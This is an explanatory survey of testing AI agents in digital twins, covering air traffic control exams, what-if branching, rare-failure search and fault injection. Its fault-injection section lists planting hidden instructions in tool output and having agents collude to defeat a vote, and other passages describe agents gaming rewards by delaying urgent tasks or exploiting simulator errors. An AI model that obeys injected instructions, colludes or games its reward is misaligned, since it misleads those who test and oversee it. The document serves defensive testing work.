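Grades that depend on judgement are useful only if the judges broadly agree. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when judges don't agree at all and 1 when they rank everything identically, was 0.64. That is far more agreement than chance would produce, though a single instructor's grade could still differ noticeably from the others. The instructors agreed as closely on the agents' runs as on the trainees'.

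Two agents took the exam. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers. Falcon plans a path for every aircraft, then repeatedly varies the paths and keeps the better ones.

| Agent and exam date | Marked satisfactory | Marked unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
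| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The written reports gave Hawk's developers specific faults to fix. In January several of its aircraft left the sector at the wrong height, and its plans covered only the short term. The developers changed its rules so that it looked for conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in good time. In August every aircraft left at the agreed height.

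One agent in the first round struggled with long-term planning. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, NATS researcher Richard Cannon explains that the developers had to limit how far ahead the agent planned so that it could calculate fast enough to keep up with the exam. A simulation that paused while the agent calculated would have hidden this problem.

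The safety grades show why the project used human examiners. Neither agent let two aircraft get too close, so a program that counted violations would have given both a perfect score. The examiners failed them because neither agent had *ensured* separation, which means giving instructions that remain safe even if the controller can do nothing more.

Suppose aircraft A has to climb through the height at which aircraft B is crossing its path. An agent might calculate that A will be 1,500 feet above B when they cross, and clear it to climb all the way. A careful controller would first clear A to 1,000 feet below B, then let it continue once they have passed. Both methods work if A climbs as predicted, but only the second is safe if A climbs slowly. Aircraft in the college exercises climb very predictably, so the first method would nearly always work there. Keane and colleagues describe an automatic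 measure that aims to detect this kind of risky clearance by simulating ahead with wide margins of uncertainty and no further instructions.

Counting violations would also have required far longer tests. An agent that lost separation once an hour on average would still have a 22% chance of completing 90 minutes without a violation. Examiners can learn more from 90 minutes because they assess the method behind each clearance as well as its result.

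Hawk's improvement also calls for some caution, because part of it may be specific to the exercises used in the test. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so the August version was apparently tested on the same ones that had produced the developers' feedback. According to Keane and colleagues, the college has 12 versions of the exam, so a retest on new ones should be possible.

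Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that either agent learned during an exam. Hawk's behaviour changed between rounds because people rewrote its rules. Falcon makes new plans as traffic changes, but its search method stays the same. The project has also trained an agent by trial and error, but that agent didn't take the 2025 exam and has a separate assurance case, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*. Each exam involved only one AI controller, so the results provide little evidence about agents that adapt to one another. The twin can host several agents at once, and Keane and colleagues aim to run trials with multiple agents in multiple sectors.

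### After the exams

Later work with controllers supports the examiners' doubts. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon direct simulated traffic. The display marked which other aircraft each agent was taking into account. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good practice. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a threat to a slower one ahead, even though the faster one was gaining at only 12 knots and would have needed 25 minutes to close the gap of 5 nautical miles. The display helped the controllers find such mistakes, and repeated mistakes lowered their trust.

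NATS has put the twin's technology to use on people before agents. NATS (2026) announced that a platform based on it had helped assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025. The project has also released BluebirdATC, an open-source version of the twin in which other groups can test their own agents. They cannot use the college's exams, which remain confidential.

The next planned step for the agents was a shadow trial in 2026. According to Karp and Iannotta, an agent would receive live data and control digital copies of the aircraft, while human controllers directed the real ones and a one-way connection kept the agent's instructions out of the operations room. Unlike the exams, this would test agents on current traffic in a real sector. But once the agent gave a different clearance from the human controller, its copy of that aircraft would leave the real one's path, and the result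 would then depend on the twin's aircraft model.

None of this permits agents to control real flights. Pepper and colleagues place live deployment outside the scope of their work, and NATS's *Project Bluebird* page describes a future in which agents help and potentially advise controllers. Several conditions a controller must be able to handle are also hard to test in the present twin. Users must set up radio failures, cabin decompressions and airspace intrusions by hand, and generating these events automatically is future work. The twin has no holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, and it represents the busy lower airspace around London's airports only in simplified form.

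Pepper and colleagues leave open whether regulators should assess the twin and the agents separately or together. Keane and colleagues assume for now that they can assess the twin alone, but they warn that unexpected behaviour could arise when the twin and the agents interact. The required accuracy may also depend on the agent. An error of a quarter of a nautical mile, about the average in the first two exam exercises, hardly matters if a controller keeps aircraft 8 miles apart. If an optimising agent plans a gap of 5.1 miles to save fuel, the same error can cause a plan that violates the separation minimum to pass the test in the twin.

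The twin would be harder to certify if it learned from live data. The team plans to adjust the aircraft model to each flight as its radar track arrives, which should improve short-term predictions. But each adjustment would change the model after its last validation, and Keane and colleagues note that current certification processes in Europe and the United States can't accommodate this kind of learning. Developers could estimate the adjusted model's accuracy by projecting its recent errors forward, but they would then have to validate the projection as well.

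## What-if runs and rehearsing adaptation in the twin

People rewrote Hawk's rules between its two exams, but agents can also learn for themselves in a twin. Agents practising for new conditions depend on what-if runs, as do human testers comparing two versions of an agent.

### Branching a snapshot

A what-if run is most useful as half of a pair:

1. Take a snapshot of the real system.
2. Make one copy of it for each branch.
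3. Change one thing in one copy, for example by loading an updated agent. The other copy is the baseline.
4. Run both branches for the same simulated time with the same random numbers.
5. Compare the results, then repeat with new random numbers until the difference is clear.

*CQTwin* (2026), a toolkit for supercomputers that run many users' jobs, supports what-if runs on simulations built from archived logs. A user can freeze a run, look at the queue, and see how the same backlog would clear under another scheduling rule. A branch with language-model agents has to copy more, so *WhatIf* (2026) also restores the agents' prompt histories. Without them, the agents would have no record of what happened before the branch.

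In *Darpan*, no event in one branch can reach another branch or the log of real events. But the real system can keep changing after the snapshot is taken. If the runs take ten minutes, the operator has to check that the situation still resembles the snapshot before acting on the results.

The shared random numbers in step 4 can save a great deal of computing. In the house with two chargers, car B has to wait until car A has finished, which happens at a random time in the 80 minutes after B arrives. B's agent checks the meter every 10 minutes, and an update would make it check every 5. Half the time this lets B start 5 minutes sooner, so the true average saving is 2.5 minutes. Here are four simulated nights, in minutes after B's arrival:

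| Night | A finishes | B starts, old version | B starts, new version, same random numbers | A finishes, different random numbers | B starts, new version, different random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 20 | 15 | 33 | 35 |
| 2 | 47 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 23 | 30 | 25 | 51 | 55 |
| 4 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 74 | 75 |
| Mean | 37.5 | 42.5 | 40 | 41.75 | 43.75 |

The update saves 2.5 minutes when the old and new versions run on the same random numbers. With different random numbers, it seems to make things worse, because A happened to finish later on the nights simulated for the new version.

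The variance of a difference between two results *X* and *Y* is:

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

The waiting time has a variance of 525 with the old version and 531.25 with the new one. If the two versions run on different random numbers, the covariance is zero, so the difference has a variance of 1,056.25 and a standard deviation of 32.5 minutes. If they share random numbers, the covariance is 525, which reduces the variance of the difference to 6.25 and its standard deviation to 2.5 minutes. To estimate the saving with a standard error of half a minute, a tester needs 25 pairs of nights with shared numbers, compared with 4,225 pairs with different numbers.

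Giving both branches the same seed is often not enough for a fair comparison, because one extra draw shifts all the later ones, just as it can stop an old seed from reproducing a failure. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) give the example of a simulated epidemic. If person 1 catches the disease, the program draws a random incubation time. If a vaccine prevents that infection, the program skips the draw, and person 2 gets the number that would have set person 1's incubation time. Person 2 may then fall ill in one branch and not in the other, although nothing in the model connects the two people. Each branch is still a valid simulation, but the comparison between them is noisy.

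Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and the name of the event, such as "infection, person 2", so that earlier draws don't affect it. Someone then has to decide which events count as the same in both branches. For example, if a patient has the same appointment with a different nurse, the random number for infection could be tied to the appointment or to that pair of people. Buffalo and colleagues regard this as a modeling choice that no program can make automatically.

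Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues measured how much this alignment reduces the number of runs needed, compared with merely reusing the seed (*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, 2024). In a model of a programme to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth, it cut the number by a factor of 38 when the programme reached 10% of mothers, but by a factor of 3 when it reached 90%. In a model of HIV prevention, the factor for infections averted was 24 after 5 simulated years and 1.4 after 50, by which time the programme had affected almost everyone. The method is therefore best suited to small updates and short runs. Testers who use a remote language model can still share the random numbers for customers' arrivals and message delays, though not those behind the model's answers.

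Shared random numbers remove only noise, not errors in the twin such as a meter that responds too fast.

### Letting the agents practise

*TwinLoop* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a twin to help agents adapt to new conditions. Each agent decides whether its vehicle does a computing task, such as video processing, itself or sends it by radio to one of 16 roadside servers. The agent tries to keep latency (the time until the task is finished) low.

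The agents don't coordinate, but they affect one another through the servers' queues. A task of 10 billion processor cycles takes 10 seconds in a vehicle that performs 1 billion cycles per second, and less than 3 seconds on an idle server that performs 3.5 billion. If five vehicles send such a task to that server at once, the last one waits more than 14 seconds for its result, not counting radio transmission.

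Every agent learns by trial and error, and after a change in conditions it makes many poor choices before it recovers. TwinLoop moves some of those choices into the twin:

1. The twin receives a snapshot with the speed, backlog and position of every server and vehicle, the rate and mix of tasks, and the weights of every agent (the learned numbers that determine its choices).
2. It starts a simulation from the snapshot, with copies of the agents. A setting called the temperature is raised so that they experiment more.
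3. For a fixed period, such as 500 simulated seconds, the copies choose where to send tasks, observe the latency and update their weights.
4. The new weights replace those of the real agents, which then go on learning in the real system.

The temperature controls how often an agent tries an option that looks inferior. If it values two options at −5 and −10, it picks the second 27% of the time at a temperature of 5 and less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1.

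Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated 2-by-2-kilometre grid of roads. After a warm-up with 45 vehicles, they changed the conditions three times, for 1,000 seconds each. The twin ran about 25 times as fast as the simulated "real" system, so a session of 500 simulated seconds took about 20 seconds. The table gives the mean latency in seconds.

| New conditions | Online learning alone | One twin session | Two sessions | Four sessions |
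|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 vehicles, heavier tasks | 18.3 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Half the servers 50–70% slower, 20% more tasks | 11.9 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Servers restored, mostly light tasks | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

One session cut mean latency by 44% after the first change. After the second, it cut the mean by only 11%, but cut 99th-percentile latency by more than half, from 66.9 to 29.9 seconds. In the third phase, when there was plenty of capacity, online learning alone did slightly better. Four sessions were worse than two in every phase. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

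The experiment supports only the claim that extra practice in an accurate simulation speeds up learning. The "real" system and the twin used the same traffic simulator, SUMO, and the same equations for radio and computing, so it didn't test a sim-to-real gap. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that a consistent snapshot was available, which takes some work to obtain in a distributed system. The snapshot included the new rate and mix of tasks, which a real operator would have to estimate just after they had changed. Detecting that conditions have changed, so that a session starts at the right time, is future work.

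Lower latency isn't evidence of safety. An agent could reduce its average latency by delaying a few urgent tasks, and its reward would rise. The algorithm copies the weights back without a release gate.

### When other agents respond to the change

TwinLoop's twin contains every vehicle's agent, and the agents learn together, so each can respond to what the others do. Most operators won't have the weights of other companies' agents, so they will have to model those agents' behaviour from past data.

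For example, an online shop's pricing agent might sell 100 headsets a day at $10. Each costs the shop $6, so it earns $400 a day. A rival has charged $10 in all the available records, so the twin's rival always charges $10. In a what-if run with a price of $9, the shop sells 150 headsets and earns $450. But the real rival has an agent that matches any lower price, which it has never done because nobody has undercut it. When the shop cuts its price to $9, the rival does too, and the shop sells 110 headsets and earns only $330.

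Economists know a more general form of this problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who described it in 1976. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) restates his model as follows:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *D*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ)

The next state of the economy, *y*ₜ₊₁, depends on its present state, a policy variable *x* such as a tax rate, people's behaviour *θ* and chance *ε*. When the government adopts a new rule for setting *x*, people learn it and change their behaviour, so *θ* changes. A model that keeps the old *θ* may fit all past data and still wrongly predict what happens under the new rule. In the shop example, the rival might learn to cut its price first instead of just matching.

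A what-if run that changes one thing can leave out other changes that would follow from it. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) illustrates this with a simulated pandemic. One run introduces the more infectious Omicron variant earlier but keeps people's behaviour the same. Another keeps the virus the same but makes people tired of restrictions and less willing to isolate, which also worsens the outbreak. In the actual Omicron wave, both changes happened together.

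To model the responses, engineers need to know what the other agents want, what they can observe and how they learn. The simulation must also run long enough for those agents to respond and for the first agent to respond in turn. If nobody knows how the rival will behave, the shop can run a branch for each plausible response. With the figures above, the price cut pays only if the rival is more than 58% likely to ignore it.

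Past behaviour is sometimes enough to predict how people will respond to a new policy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that estimates from old data remain usable when a change is so modest that the public would take a long time to notice it. This is less reassuring for software agents, which may check prices every second. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) discusses another case, in which people care only about the path they expect a policy variable to take and not about the rule behind it. In a linear model, their past reactions to expected changes then still apply under a new rule.

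*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that language models are less exposed to the Lucas critique because they can reason about a new situation instead of following a fixed rule. Their responses may still be wrong, and the simulated customers in τ-bench were far more cooperative than people. The argument is stronger when the other party is a language-model agent and the twin can run the same model with the same instructions, tools and memory.

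### Learning to exploit the twin's errors

An agent that learns in a twin can also come to rely on the twin's errors. Suppose 100 strategies would all give a latency of 10 seconds in the real system, and the twin's estimates are right on average but each has a random error of typically 1 second. The strategy that looks best in the twin will appear to take about 7.5 seconds, and a learner that tries more strategies will find larger errors. Choosing that strategy does no harm here because all of them are equally good, but if some are worse in reality, a favorable error can make one of those look best.

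*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one strategy above another that performs better in the real system. The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the set of possible strategies is large enough and the model's ranking differs at all from the real one, leaving aside cases in which all strategies are equally good. The proof doesn't show that a learner will find the pair, or that the loss will be large.

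Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, shows that an ordinary accuracy check may reveal little about whether a simulator is good enough to develop walking strategies. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the next state of a four-legged robot and then continues from its own predictions. Singh retrained 18 copies of it on data from a separate physics simulation. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them produced walking strategies that failed in the physics simulation, while the original produced one that worked. Singh also tested whether any check could reliably identify the good simulators, but the results were inconclusive. The study did not use a real robot.

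*World-Gymnast* (2026) used a real robot to compare strategies, including some trained in simulations of the exact test set-ups, which it calls digital twins. These transferred poorly. They did worse than strategies trained in a learned simulator at every task except closing a drawer, even though the latter's training had not included the test tasks.

A common defence is to vary the twin's parameters during training, so that a trick that works only at one value stops working. Liu and David describe a robotic hand that learned to handle objects in simulations with varying sizes, masses and friction, and could then handle real ones. In TwinLoop, varying quantities such as vehicle speed and task size by 5% made little difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the uniform road network, but the twin also already matched the "real" system, so there was no gap for the variation to cover.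 Engineers can vary only what the twin contains, and if its meter has no delay, they may not think of varying the delay.

Another defence is to train several models on the same data and distrust them where they disagree. *Digital Twin Calibration with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lowers the reward in uncertain regions while a strategy is being learned, but seeks out those regions when choosing what to measure next in the real system. In Singh's audit, disagreement between five networks was a good guide to where the errors were largest (rank correlation 0.90 over 100 steps), but it greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, when about 68% should have, so a safety margin based on that disagreement would have been far too small.

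Short runs give errors less time to build up. For systems with a finite number of states and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon:

*H* = ½ [1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)]

Here *δ* is the largest error in the model's probabilities for what follows an action, and *ε* is the largest disagreement the user will tolerate. In runs of up to *H* steps, one strategy can't beat another by more than *ε* in the model and lose to it by more than *ε* in the real system. With *δ* = 0.01 and *ε* = 1, *H* is 11 steps. Reducing *δ* by a factor of 100 raises *H* only to 101. This is a worst-case guarantee, so longer runs may also be fine.

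The experimental evidence on short runs is mixed. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on one control task, and suggests this was because it made short predictions and replanned at every step. But in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) got good results on 33 benchmark datasets with runs typically 64 to 512 steps long, while their short versions failed. A learner that stops early has to guess the value of everything that would have come later, and those guesses were too optimistic. Ni and colleagues ended a run when their models disagreed too much, which may be a better rule than a fixed length.

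A learner's new behaviour can also fall outside the data that engineers used to build the simulator. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore retrained the simulator on new data collected after the robot's strategy had changed. It also started many runs just before critical moments, such as a grasp, so that fewer errors had built up by then. The average success rate on a set of simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that used the same number of recorded attempts but a fixed simulator reached 50.9%.

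Even with these defences, an agent's final score in its training twin isn't a fair test. Training favours whatever scores well there, whether through skill or an error in the twin, so the score will tend to be too high. Testers should measure the agent somewhere it hasn't trained, such as a separately built simulator or a small trial on the real system, and compare the result with the twin's prediction.

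## Searching the twin for rare failures

Even a fair test will usually miss a failure that happens once in a million runs. To find such failures, testers can make dangerous conditions more common in the twin, have a program search for a path to failure, or introduce faults on purpose. They then have to work out whether the failures they find could happen in the real system.

### Why random runs take so long

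Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, and a tester estimates *p* as the share of failures in *n* independent runs. The standard error of this estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing by *p* gives the relative error, which for a small *p* is very nearly:

relative error = 1 / √(*np*)

For a relative error of 10%, the tester has to see about 100 failures (*np* = 100), however rare they are. That takes 100/*p* runs, or 100 million if *p* is one in a million. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a faster way to estimate rare failures of AI models, gives a figure that follows the same rule, about 10 million runs for a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

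An estimate falls within one standard error of the true value only about two thirds of the time. To be 95% sure that the estimate is within 10% of the true value, the tester needs nearly four times as many runs. At one second per run, even 100 million runs would take a single computer more than three years.

### Making dangerous conditions more common

Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality and then corrects for having done so. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of the conditions *x* in reality and *q*(*x*) their probability in the test. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from *n* runs is:

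*p* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Each failure therefore counts for less than one, in proportion to how much the test exaggerated its chances.

Suppose the makers of the two chargers have each agent announce that it is about to start charging. An agent that receives the other's announcement waits a random time before trying again. The two now overload the house only if both cars are ready at the same moment, the network loses A's announcement, and it also loses B's. If each of these three events has a 1% chance on any night, independently of the others, the house is overloaded on one night in a million.

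In the twin, the tester raises the probability of each of the three conditions to 50%, so an eighth of the runs end in an overload. The ratio of real to test probability is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for each condition, so every overload has a weight of 0.02³ = 0.000008. If 100 of 800 runs end in an overload, the estimate is 100 × 0.000008 / 800, or one in a million. Reaching a relative error of 10% now takes about 700 runs instead of 100 million.

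The result is accurate only if the probabilities used in the weights are accurate. Both announcements travel over the same Wi-Fi, so an outage that blocks one may block the other. If the network loses B's announcement half the time when it loses A's, the real overload rate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 50 in a million. A tester who assumes the losses are independent will still get one in a million, and more runs will make that wrong figure look more certain.

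Importance sampling can also mislead when every ratio is correct. Suppose the agents have a second fault, in which each ignores the other's announcement if both cars are ready and both announcements arrive in the same millisecond. When both cars are ready and both announcements arrive, the chance that they arrive in the same millisecond is 4 in 10,000, which raises the true overload rate to 4.9 in a million. In the twin, the second fault appears about once in 20,000 runs. A tester who does 700 runs has a 97% chance of never seeing it and will then report about one in a million. In the other 3% of cases, a single run with a weight of 0.078 pushes the estimate above 110 in a million.

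*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. The test produces many failures, but too few of a kind that matters in reality. If the tester made the network lose every announcement, the second fault could never appear. The method works only if *q* is above zero for all conditions that can occur in reality and cause a failure.

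### Automated cars in hostile traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2023) applied importance sampling to automated driving. The researchers began with a traffic simulation fitted to recordings of ordinary driving. In the test version, the other vehicles still drive this way almost all the time, but at critical moments a neural network sets the probability that one selected vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The program reduces each crash's weight in proportion to how much more likely the test made it, so the results stay realistic even though the traffic is more dangerous.

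Training the network was difficult because most driving is uneventful and contains almost no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues discarded the non-critical time steps, more than 99% of the total, and trained only on the rest. In a simpler task, where the goal was to make the car crash as often as possible, a network trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

On a simulated 400-metre stretch of a two-lane highway, the automated car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests with ordinary traffic and once in 310 tests with the hostile traffic. Estimating its crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, took 190 million tests with ordinary traffic or an average of 91,000 with hostile traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added simulated vehicles around it. They reached the same precision after 156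 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

They also ran 234 million ordinary simulated tests to check the weights. The weighted and ordinary results agreed on the rates of different crash types, the speeds at impact and the near misses, to within the precision of the estimates. One variant of the training method failed this check. Its traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the weighted crash rate was too low, so a test that produces more failures is not necessarily better.

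Feng and colleagues call their simulation's estimates unbiased because on average they equal those from the ordinary traffic simulation. Any error in the ordinary simulation therefore carries over to their estimates. The study varied the vehicles' movements and the shape of the road, but not the weather or the road signs.

### Adaptive stress testing

Testers often need to know how a failure happens before they need to know its rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used a learning algorithm to search for the most likely path to a failure. The likelihood matters because an adversary with no limits can nearly always cause an accident, for example by making an oncoming car swerve at the last moment.

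The algorithm controls everything that happens by chance in the simulation, such as pilots' manoeuvres. It earns a reward as follows:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of what it chose. Unlikely events therefore cost more.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing.

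Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest reward is the most likely failure. For the chargers, the logarithms add up to −13.8 if the network loses both announcements and −12.4 if both arrive in the same millisecond. A search that found both paths would return the second, which the importance sampling test nearly always missed.

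The algorithm doesn't need access to the tested system's internal state. It chooses a random seed for each step and can return to any earlier point by replaying the same seeds. It builds a tree of these choices, spending most of its time on branches that have scored well while still trying new ones.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found one from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft case. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, so these shares are not accident rates.

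Some of the failures with three aircraft can't occur with two. The systems coordinate in pairs, each telling the other which way to go. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others climb or descend around it. In some runs, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so none of them moved out of the way.

A variant of the method can test updates by running the old and new systems side by side and rewarding the algorithm for finding a situation in which only one of them fails. Lee and colleagues ran 2,700 searches in each direction and found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. In earlier large random simulations, ACAS X had reduced the risk of near collisions by 17% to 54%. An update can therefore be safer overall and still fail in situations that the old version handled safely.

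### Injecting faults

In fault injection, the tester breaks something and watches how the system responds. Engineers used it on processors and memory before applying it to distributed systems. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), chaos engineering, the practice of causing failures in a live service, grew out of a set of Netflix tools called the Simian Army. A twin allows such experiments without putting customers at risk.

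*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists faults to inject into groups of language-model agents and the response to expect from a sound system:

| Fault | How the tester causes it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow agent | Delay its reply beyond the time limit | The coordinator retries, then escalates the problem |
| Crashed agent | Stop it in the middle of a task | The coordinator gives the task to another agent |
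| Malformed message | Send a message in the wrong format | The receiver returns an error |
| False output | Put a wrong fact into an agent's answer | A checking agent rejects it |
| Malicious instruction | Hide an instruction in a tool's output | The agent ignores it |
| Collusion | Have two agents agree on a wrong answer | A majority vote or an independent checker catches it |

The last response works only if the honest agents outnumber the others. Two colluding agents in a group of three would win the vote.

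A fault-injection test needs a baseline, like any what-if run. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents. It marks each fault in the log and keeps the log's structure the same, so the run with faults can be compared with the baseline step by step.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected 15,882 faults into the messages of language-model agents working on 100 tasks, such as shopping online and repairing software. The faults included lost, late, outdated, incomplete and corrupted messages. Of the affected runs, 80.2% failed. Some of these would have failed without the faults, and the scoring could count a correct answer as a failure if the evidence for it had not reached the final agents.

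How the agents were connected mattered more than which model they used. In two of the three arrangements, the worker's findings could reach the final decision by only one route, and about 3% of runs affected by a fault succeeded. The third arrangement also sent a copy of the findings directly to the deciding agent, and 53.0% succeeded. Most of this advantage came from faults in the handoff of findings, which the copy bypassed. The advantage would disappear if a fault hit both routes. In matched comparisons, switching to this arrangement turned 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs into successes, while changing the model did so for 0.2% to 4.5%.

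Whether a fault makes a run fail can depend on when it occurs. In a set of website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues compared 110 runs in which a worker lost a page of data. The worker later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs in which it received no further table all failed. When the final handoff was lost instead, every run of the same tasks failed, because the agents had already finished collecting data.

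Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning. The share rose to 76.2% among those in which part of a message was missing. An incomplete message can still look normal to the agent that reads it, whereas a lost handoff always produced a visible problem. A tester who watches only for error messages will therefore miss many of these failures.

The researchers put a fault into every affected run, so none of these figures is a failure rate in service. To calculate that rate, a tester has to weight the results by how often each fault occurs in practice, as in importance sampling. If losing a handoff ruins every task, but only 1 task in 10,000 loses one, lost handoffs ruin 1 task in 10,000.

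*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects faults that can be permanent, brief or recurring. It bases their frequencies on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in 1,774 open-source projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. These frequencies are more realistic than guesses, but developers may be less likely to report a fault that goes away when they try again.

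### Sorting real faults from errors in the twin

A simulated failure may come from the agents or from an error in the twin. Testers can check this in stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. Repeat the run from its saved seed and events to see whether the failure recurs.
2. Check whether the conditions that led to it can arise in reality.
3. Vary the twin's uncertain settings, such as message delays, within their plausible ranges.
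4. Run the scenario in a more detailed or separately built model.
5. Try to reproduce the failure on the real hardware or software under controlled conditions.

The second check can lower a failure's priority without ruling it out. In some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot suddenly steered towards another aircraft. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it instructs them to climb or descend. These warnings make such mistakes less likely, but the simulator did not include them.

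Pedestrian tests by Borg and colleagues showed that simulators can disagree widely, so the most informative comparisons use hardware. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used a digital copy of a test track to simulate an automated car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated on the road. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers then tried seven cases on the track with a real car and a dummy. Setting up took about eight people half a day, so testers can't try every simulated failure this way.

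*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) used a small wheeled robot that steers by camera. A program searched for small changes to the camera image that would make the robot leave its track. The researchers simulated 60 of these changes twice each, counted each simulated run as a separate prediction, and tried the changes on the physical robot.

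| Test | Unsafe in simulation | Also unsafe on hardware | Safe in simulation | Unsafe on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 8 track runs | 5 | 15 track runs | 1 |
| Robot with altered camera images | 61 predictions | 58 | 59 predictions | 28 |

The false alarm rate was 3 in 8 for the car and 3 in 61 for the robot. The car's rate overstates the problem, because the eight runs repeated two simulated failures four times each, and both failures occurred on the track at least twice. A tester who had tried each case only once might have dismissed a real fault, because the car behaved differently from run to run. In one case that was safe in the simulation, the car's smallest distance from the pedestrian varied between about 3 and 14 metres.

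A simulated failure was strong evidence that the physical robot would also fail, but nearly half of the simulated successes became failures on the hardware, so a success in simulation meant little. Tighter turns on the physical track may explain some of these failures. The altered images came from a search for failures, so these proportions don't apply to ordinary driving. Each study tested a single machine, so neither shows how often failures between interacting agents would recur in reality.

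### When a search finds nothing

A failure that testers reproduce on the real system proves that a fault exists, but a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that the system has no faults. When Lee and colleagues found no near collision from a starting position, they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one. Random runs without a failure at least put an upper limit on the failure rate in the twin, but that calculation doesn't apply to a search, because a search doesn't choose its runs at random.

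A search that finds no failures therefore needs a measure of coverage, the share of relevant conditions that it tried. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. Suppose five agents can all message one another, which gives 20 one-way channels. With five kinds of message fault and three stages of a task, there are 300 cases to try. A search that made a million runs on 60 of them has covered 20% and provides no evidence about the other 240. Testing all 300 one at a time would still leave 44,850 pairs of faults untested. If the agents learn, the outcome of each case may also depend on what they have learned so far.

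Testers can also measure how good the search is by planting known faults in a copy of the agents. If the search finds 18 of 20, an empty result on the original agents deserves more weight than if it finds 4. The planted faults have to resemble the ones testers fear, since a search that is good at finding lost messages may be poor at finding collusion. Testers can also use known faults in the original system to check the search. The developers of ACAS X already knew about the problem with three aircraft, so its rediscovery was evidence that the search could find faults of that kind.

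## Forecasts from simulation that were checked after release

Testers can check a simulated failure rate by recording it before they know the outcome and then measuring the same rate in the real system. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for new versions of ChatGPT. They replayed recorded conversations to a new language model, froze their forecasts, and later compared them with the released model's behaviour in ordinary use. Their simulation isn't a digital twin in the strict sense, because it has no model of ChatGPT's users and sends nothing back to the running service.

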